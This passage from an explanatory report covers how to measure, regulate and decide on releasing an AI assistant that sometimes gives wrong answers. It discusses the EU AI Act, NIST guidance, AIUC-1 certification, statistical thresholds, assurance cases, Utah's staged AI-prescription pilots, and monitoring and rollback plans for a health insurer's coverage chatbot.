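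It would probably help the insurer less than it helped OpenAI. Riehl was a journalist with good reason to doubt a chatbot's account of a lawsuit. A member who asks the insurer's own assistant what the plan covers has every reason to believe the answer, because the insurer wrote the plan. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site. The tribunal said customers shouldn't have to check one part of a company's website against another, and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The award was only about C$650 and the decision doesn't bind American courts, but a wrong answer about MRI approval is much closer to this case than to *Walters*.

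### The EU's accuracy duties

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a general legal duty to measure accuracy. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

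Other articles set out what must support the declaration. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before putting it on the market, against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance to suit its purpose. Article 10 requires the test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy. For an assistant that answers from plan documents, those might include the weeks after the plans change.

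The Act doesn't define accuracy for a system that writes free text or mention a hallucination rate. A provider could declare the share of correct claims, the share of correct answers or something else. That choice can change the result as much as it did for the legal systems in the GDPR test. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and European standards bodies are working on more detailed technical standards.

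These standards were late, which is one reason the EU postponed the duties in 2026. The main dates are now:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

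Systems already in use when the duties start are mostly exempt until someone changes their design significantly. After that, a provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Many chatbots that hallucinate will never come under Article 15, because the Act classifies systems by their purpose, not by how often they are wrong. For health insurance, the list of high-risk uses covers assessing people's risk and setting their prices. An assistant that only explains what a plan covers is probably not on that list, even though a wrong answer could lead a member to go without treatment. If the insurer operated in the EU, it would have to tell members that they were talking to an AI, but Article 15 would not require it to declare how often the AI was wrong. If it later used the assistant to help set premiums, Article 15's accuracy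 duties would apply.

For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance. Outside assessment is required mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already need it under other laws. Hazard analysis standards for medical devices can therefore matter more to a maker of clinical software than Article 15 currently does.

### NIST's advice on confabulation

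NIST published its *Generative AI Profile* in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risks. It lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One is "confabulation", in which a system confidently presents false or erroneous content. The term also covers output that departs from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts what the system wrote earlier in the same context.

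NIST's definition is close to the one used in this report, since it covers both falsehood and departure from a source. Because it includes the word "confidently", evaluators can count hedged answers separately. But the profile has no rule for an inference that goes slightly beyond a document, so two evaluators could both follow NIST and report different rates.

NIST's Generative AI Profile warns against judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal assessments. For instance, passing a professional licensing exam doesn't show that a model is reliable in that profession. NIST recommends comparing outputs with known correct answers, checking the sources and citations in outputs before and after launch, and using more than one evaluation method. Its general AI Risk Management Framework adds that test conditions should resemble those in which people will use the system, and that the assessors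 should include people who didn't build it.

This advice is sound but not binding. A company can follow the profile selectively, or say that it is "aligned with NIST" without having measured confabulation, so a buyer who hears that phrase should ask for the test results.

State insurance regulators have more power over the insurer than NIST does. Many have told insurers to govern and test the AI they use in decisions that affect consumers, by adopting a model bulletin from their national association. The bulletin sets no limit on hallucination rates either.

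### A certificate with outside testing

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, which are systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. It covers reliability, security, privacy and several other subjects. To be certified, a company must have safeguards against hallucinated outputs, test the system internally before deployment, and hire an outside party to test for hallucinations at least every three months. An accredited auditor then checks whether the company has met the standard's requirements.

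The standard's main advantage is its regular outside tests. In most cases, neither the FTC nor the EU asks for similar tests, and repeated testing could catch errors that appear when a vendor changes the model or the documents.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the startup that created AIUC-1, makes money from it by selling certification and insurance for AI agents. Selling certificates gives the company a reason to pass more customers, but insuring certified products gives it a reason to make the tests strict, because it loses money when those products fail. The reason to be strict is weaker if other firms carry most of the risk. Buyers can't tell from the business model alone which incentive is stronger.

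The certificate also sets no general maximum for the hallucination rate. The customer defines the risk categories for its own application, and a coverage assistant and a sales chatbot could both pass with very different rates. As with Singapore's voluntary Starter Kit, a buyer needs the details of the test as well as the result, so the insurer should ask a certified vendor for the tester's full report and check whether the test used plan documents like the insurer's own.

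### How the requirements compare

| | Defines the error? | Requires a test of the system? | Requires representative cases? | Requires independence? | Sets a number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces settlement (binds Pieces) | No, Pieces must explain its own metric | No | No | Only if Pieces chooses an audit over disclosure | No |
| FTC advertising rule (binds most US advertisers) | No | Only to support a claim about the system | Not in general, but Workado must record why its test data suit expected uses | No | No |
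| EU AI Act (will bind providers of high-risk systems) | No | Yes | Yes | For a minority of systems | No |
| NIST's profile and framework (voluntary) | Yes | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | No |
| AIUC-1 (voluntary) | The customer sets its own categories | Yes | Depends on the tester | Yes | No |

The empty last column is defensible, since an error rate that is tolerable for opening hours would be far too high for cancer treatment. The lack of a definition is harder to justify, because a regulator could let each company set its own limit and still require all of them to state what they count as an error and whether the rate is per claim or per answer. The Pieces settlement requires roughly this of one company, and others could do the same with little effort.

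None of the five requires a company to compare its new system with the one it replaces. The insurer could test version B on representative questions, hire an outside tester and declare an error rate of 5% without finding out that its staff are wrong only 4% of the time. The FTC's rule comes closest, but it requires a comparison only from a company that advertises one. A vendor that claims its product hallucinates less than a rival's needs evidence about both products.

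## Deciding that the evidence is enough

After the tests, the insurer has a long list of numbers and must still decide whether to give members version B. That decision is easier to make, and harder to bias, if the insurer chose in advance which results would be good enough.

### Setting the threshold

The insurer can derive a threshold from the harm it is willing to tolerate. Suppose it decides that wrong answers should harm no more than 60 members a month. If members miss half of B's serious errors and act on 30% of the ones they miss, 50,000 answers can contain at most 400 serious errors, a rate of 0.8%. If members miss 70%, the highest acceptable rate falls to 0.57%, so the threshold is only as reliable as the guess about members' behaviour. Somebody also has to justify the figure of 60. And since version A harms about 84 members a month by the insurer's own estimate, rejecting B for exceeding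 the limit could leave members with a version that also exceeds it.

For errors that could do severe or irreversible harm, IMDA recommends "hard gates", where even rare failures are unacceptable. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, normally passes a chatbot if 95% of its responses are safe, but a single piece of harmful specialised advice requires investigation whatever the overall score. A hard gate is a good rule for deciding what to fix, but passing it doesn't show that the failure never happens, because a system that passes 200 such questions could still fail on up to 1.5% of similar ones.

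Another starting point is current human performance. IMDA considers it reasonable to expect a system that replaces people to do at least as well as they do. The insurer's staff are wrong 4% of the time, so B, at 5%, would fail. But a system and staff with the same error rate can cause different patterns of harm. An employee who misremembers the approval rule misleads the members they speak to, while a system with an outdated document can mislead everyone who asks. Staff may also do the job badly, which would make matching them a low standard.

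The insurer could instead allow B to be worse than A by no more than a small margin. This is practical because both versions can answer the same questions, but small increases can add up over several releases. If each release may add 0.2 percentage points to the serious error rate, five releases could raise it from 0.8% to 1.8%. The insurer can prevent this by comparing every future version with A's original rate rather than the latest release's. A baseline can also be too poor to serve as a standard, since a version could beat one that is wrong 8% of the time and still make too many errors.

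Because each method has a different weakness, the insurer combines them. Before the test, it writes down four conditions:

- B gives fewer hallucinated answers per question than A.
- B and the staff who handle its declined questions get no more than 7.5% of questions wrong between them, against about 8% now.
- B's serious error rate is at most 0.2 points above A's.
- B's omission rate is at most 2.5 points above A's.

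It also writes down a fallback. If only the condition on serious errors remains unmet, B may answer low-stakes questions.

IMDA lets an organisation loosen a threshold after testing if it can justify the change, for example because a later safeguard will catch some of the errors. Chatrath and colleagues apply a stricter rule. They report a system that misses its target as not qualified, and they require a new test on unseen cases after any change to its rules for human review. The stricter rule is better here because the insurer can add the safeguard to the system and test the two together.

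### Why the bound has to meet the threshold

Suppose the limit is a 6% error rate and the test has only 50 questions. A system with a true error rate of 8% will make three errors or fewer about 43% of the time, giving a measured rate of 6% or lower. An organisation that looks only at the measured rate would then approve it.

The safer rule requires the upper confidence bound to be below the limit. With 50 questions, only a perfect score meets this rule, giving a 95% upper bound of 5.8%. The bad system would get a perfect score just 1.5% of the time.

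A good system would usually fail such a small test too. A system that is wrong 4% of the time has a 13% chance of passing with 50 questions, but nearly a 90% chance with 1,000. Judging by the bound therefore gives a product team a reason to run a larger test. If the measured rate were used instead, a poor system could pass a small test by luck.

Chatrath and colleagues apply the same rule to reliability, whose lower bound must exceed the target. They also address the common problem that nobody has measured how well people handle the cases the system passes to them. An evaluator can assume a success rate, but the result then holds only under that assumption, and the evaluator should publish the lowest rate at which the system would still qualify.

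For the insurer, if staff get 4% of B's 200 declined questions wrong, the combined error rate is 5.8%, with an upper bound of 6.9%. B would still meet the 7.5% limit if staff got up to about 6.8% of those questions wrong. Measuring the staff's error rate is better than assuming it. If staff answer the same 200 questions and graders find eight errors, the combined upper bound is 7.1%, still under the limit.

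### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim to the evidence for it and lists its assumptions and what would defeat it. Engineers have long written assurance cases about safety, called safety cases, for aircraft and nuclear plants, and AI researchers have borrowed the method. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks the ability to do unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways such harm could happen, chooses test tasks to represent each, and uses the model's results on those tasks to support the main claim. Each step can be challenged, particularly the inference from test tasks to real attacks.

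The insurer's argument has similar gaps between what it measured and what it wants to conclude:

| Step in the argument | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| B made fewer errors in the test, so it will make fewer in use | The test questions resemble the ones members will ask | Monitoring finds many questions of a kind the test left out |
| Graders found fewer errors in B's answers, so there were fewer | Graders catch the same share of each version's errors | Graders miss more of the errors planted in B's answers |
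| B can safely answer low-stakes questions | The system keeps serious questions away from B | A sample of B's questions includes many about approval |

Critics object that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In 2006, for example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork.

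The usual response is to have somebody independent challenge the case, which helps only if the challenger checks the work and can delay the launch. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, but the review found that the adviser had supported the sign-off without properly checking the work. The insurer could give an outside tester the logs, a copy of version B and a month to find a defeater, then publish every objection beside the product team's answer. Paying the tester the same fee whatever the outcome removes one reason to be lenient with version B.

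### The evidence file

The evidence file contains what a challenger needs to check the argument. The example below is for version B and uses invented results that build on the earlier ones.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | A statement presented as fact that is false, or that the plan documents, member's record and action log do not support. Main unit: flawed answers per question |
| System version | Model, instructions, documents, tools, filters and routing rules, frozen on 1 October |
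| Sampling plan | 1,000 questions drawn at random from a year of requests, none of them used to tune B |
| Grader validation | Graders who didn't know which version wrote each answer caught 27 of 30 errors planted in A's answers and 27 of 30 in B's |
| Paired result | 80 flawed answers from A and 50 from B. Fall of 3.0 points, interval 1.4 to 4.6 |
| Coverage and omissions | A answered 95% of questions and B 80%. B and staff got 5.8% wrong, upper bound 7.1%. Omissions rose from 40 to 46 per 1,000 questions, and the interval for the increase ends at 2.4 points |
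| Severity | 8 serious errors from A and 10 from B. Interval from 0.6 points fewer to 1.0 more |
| User study | With 90 members per version, members missed 70% of A's serious errors and 50% of B's |
| Limits | No questions about next year's plans. English only. Too small to measure errors rarer than about 3 in 1,000 |
| Sign-off | The executive who accepts the remaining risk, the challenger's objections and the replies, and an expiry date of 31 December |

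Thirty planted errors per version are too few to rule out that the graders catch 15 percentage points fewer of B's errors than of A's. But if they caught 90% of A's errors and only 75% of B's, the true totals would be about 89 for A and 67 for B, so B would still have fewer errors.

The user study is less reassuring. Its result of 50% from 90 people is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 60%. B would harm as many people as A if members missed 56% of B's serious errors, and the study doesn't rule out a rate that high.

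Someone who is outside the product team and will have to answer for the consequences should sign off. The head of the phone service should sign off too, because at full release B would send staff 7,500 more questions a month than A does.

### The decision

Version B meets the conditions on hallucinated answers, the combined error rate and omissions. It doesn't meet the condition on serious errors, because the interval extends to 1.0 point above A's rate, which is over the limit of 0.2. Chatrath and colleagues allow a verdict of "insufficient evidence", which fits this result better than "failed" because B may be either better or slightly worse than A on serious errors.

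The insurer therefore uses its fallback and releases B only for low-stakes questions, where the worst likely result is inconvenience or a small bill. Questions about approval, expensive treatment or whether the plan covers a serious illness still go to A. If the insurer had thought of this split only after seeing the results, it would have needed new test questions.

Of the 1,000 test questions, 800 were low-stakes. A got 60 of these wrong and B got 34, so the error rate was about 3.3 percentage points lower for B, with an interval of 1.5 to 5.0. None of the errors was serious, but that result alone is consistent with up to 150 serious errors in 40,000 questions a month. The decision therefore also relies on the narrow definition of low stakes.

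The split adds a sorter that decides which version gets each question. The sorter could make a mistake when, for example, a member asks for a clinic's opening hours and adds "and do I need approval for the scan?" Suppose it wrongly sends B 2% of serious questions, or 200 of the 10,000 that arrive each month. If all the serious errors in the test came from serious questions, B would make about 10 serious errors on those 200, where A would have made 8. That is a small increase of about two a month, but the insurer should still set the sorter to treat doubtful questions as serious.

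Meanwhile, the insurer runs a silent trial of B on the serious questions, with A's answers as the baseline. If the versions are equally good, the insurer would need about 35,000 ordinary questions for an 80% chance of showing that B is within the margin. Testing only serious questions, which are a fifth of the total, reduces this to about 7,000, or less than a month's supply. If the two versions agree in substance on 85% of them, graders have to check only about 1,060 pairs of answers, which would take 530 hours at 15 minutes per answer.

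### How much evidence different uses need

IMDA advises broader and deeper testing when the stakes are higher, because higher stakes require more confidence. It doesn't rank kinds of evidence or match them to uses, so the grading below is this report's own synthesis. Low stakes means inconvenience or a small loss, medium stakes means a substantial loss that somebody can put right, and high stakes means lasting damage to someone's health or life.

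| Evidence, weakest first | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's benchmark score for the model | Shortlist only | Shortlist only | Shortlist only |
| Vendor's test of its finished product | Small pilot | Shortlist only | Shortlist only |
| Organisation's own system test on representative requests, with validated graders | Release | Small pilot | Silent trial |
| Paired comparison with the baseline, with intervals and severity grades | Release | Release if staff check a sample | Silent trial |
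| The same, plus a silent trial and a user study | Release | Release | Pilot in which staff approve every answer |
| Independent field trial that measures harm | Release | Release | Release with close monitoring |

An organisation may release a low-stakes system after testing only that system, but it must compare the system with the old one before claiming that the new one hallucinates less. The order also holds only if each study is done well. A paired test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions is better evidence than a field trial that counts only complaints.

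Even a field trial as large as Penda's can miss rare serious harm, so for high-stakes uses some of the evidence has to come from using the system after release, while people are still checking its output.

### A staged release in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from a company called Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, describes three stages of physician review:

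| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every prescription, after the system has issued it |
| 3 | Later patients | A weekly sample |

The design also limits the harm an error can cause. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system treats only adults, doesn't treat severe acne, and chooses from preapproved topical treatments.

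Time alone doesn't move the pilot forward. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's conditions for advancing, which include 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks. (ABC News gives the last stage as a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or one that the system passed to a physician.)

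These conditions are clear, and the company published them in advance, but 100 patients are too few to establish 95% agreement. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be as low as about 90%. For that lower bound to exceed 95%, they could disagree with only one. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations so far. If the true rate were 96%, the system would have a 79% chance of reaching 95 out of 100, but only a 9% chance of reaching 99. At the same rate, a pilot would need about 2,700 patients to have an 80% chance of putting the lower bound above 95%.

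That would be a very long first stage for an acne cream, and the looser rule is defensible because physicians still review every case in stage 2. It is harder to defend for moving to stage 3, when most prescriptions go unchecked. Even if none of 500 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be 0.6%. Agreement is also an indirect measure of quality, because a physician who sees the system's choice first may accept it too readily, and two good physicians can prefer different creams.

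The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), adds some outside control. It lasts 12 months, requires signed approval for any change to the protocol, and lets state-vetted auditors receive anonymised data for statistical validation. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm, which gives the company a financial reason to find errors early.

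An earlier Utah pilot shows that introducing AI in stages doesn't settle every argument. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10% (Dinsmore, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*). In April, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*), in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Reported incidents had ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published medical scale (Hooper Lundy), but reports leave out incidents that nobody noticed.

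The insurer could release B in the same way. Staff would first approve its first 500 low-stakes replies. B would then answer a random tenth of members, and staff would read every reply the same day. If the results matched the test, B would answer the remaining members too. Claims staff and clinicians should see the plan before launch, while their objections can still change it.

### When evidence expires

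Everything in the evidence file describes version B on 1 October, answering last year's questions from this year's documents. Each of these will change.

| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, including one the vendor substitutes | Nearly every result | The full paired test and the grader validation |
| New plan documents in January | Expected answers and document search | The system test, with updated answers and questions from last January |
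| New users, such as members of a retirees' plan | The sampling plan and user study | A test on questions from the new group, and a small user study |
| New rules for sorting or declining questions | Coverage and the limits on B's use | A test on unseen questions |

The vendor's contract should require notice before the model changes. If it doesn't, the insurer could run the same few dozen questions every night and investigate any change in the answers.

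Some changes happen without warning, so graders should also check a random sample of live answers. B got 34 of the 800 low-stakes questions wrong (4.25%), so a monthly sample of 400 should contain about 17 wrong answers. If the insurer investigates whenever graders find 26 or more, it will have a false alarm about once every four years and a better than 90% chance of noticing within a month if the rate doubles. It would notice a rise to 6% in only about 38% of months. Adding up several months' results makes smaller changes easier to see.

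Random samples of this size will rarely catch a serious error. Staff should also review every complaint, every employee correction, and a separate sample of answers that mention approval or expensive treatment, because B shouldn't give such answers. The insurer can compare these results with its forecasts, as OpenAI did after its releases, to learn which of its tests to trust next time.

The insurer should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, which is a return to the earlier version. One confirmed serious error with a cause that could affect other members, such as a wrong document, should send the affected topic back to A at once. If a monthly sample is over the limit, the insurer might take a few days to investigate first. Whoever is on duty needs the authority to switch back without calling a meeting.

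The insurer should also keep version A's documents current after B takes over, because otherwise a rollback in February would bring back answers that give last year's $20 copayment. It should practise switching back to A before B launches. Switching back doesn't help members who have already read a wrong answer, so staff should use the logs to find them and send a correction, starting with anyone who has a scan booked.
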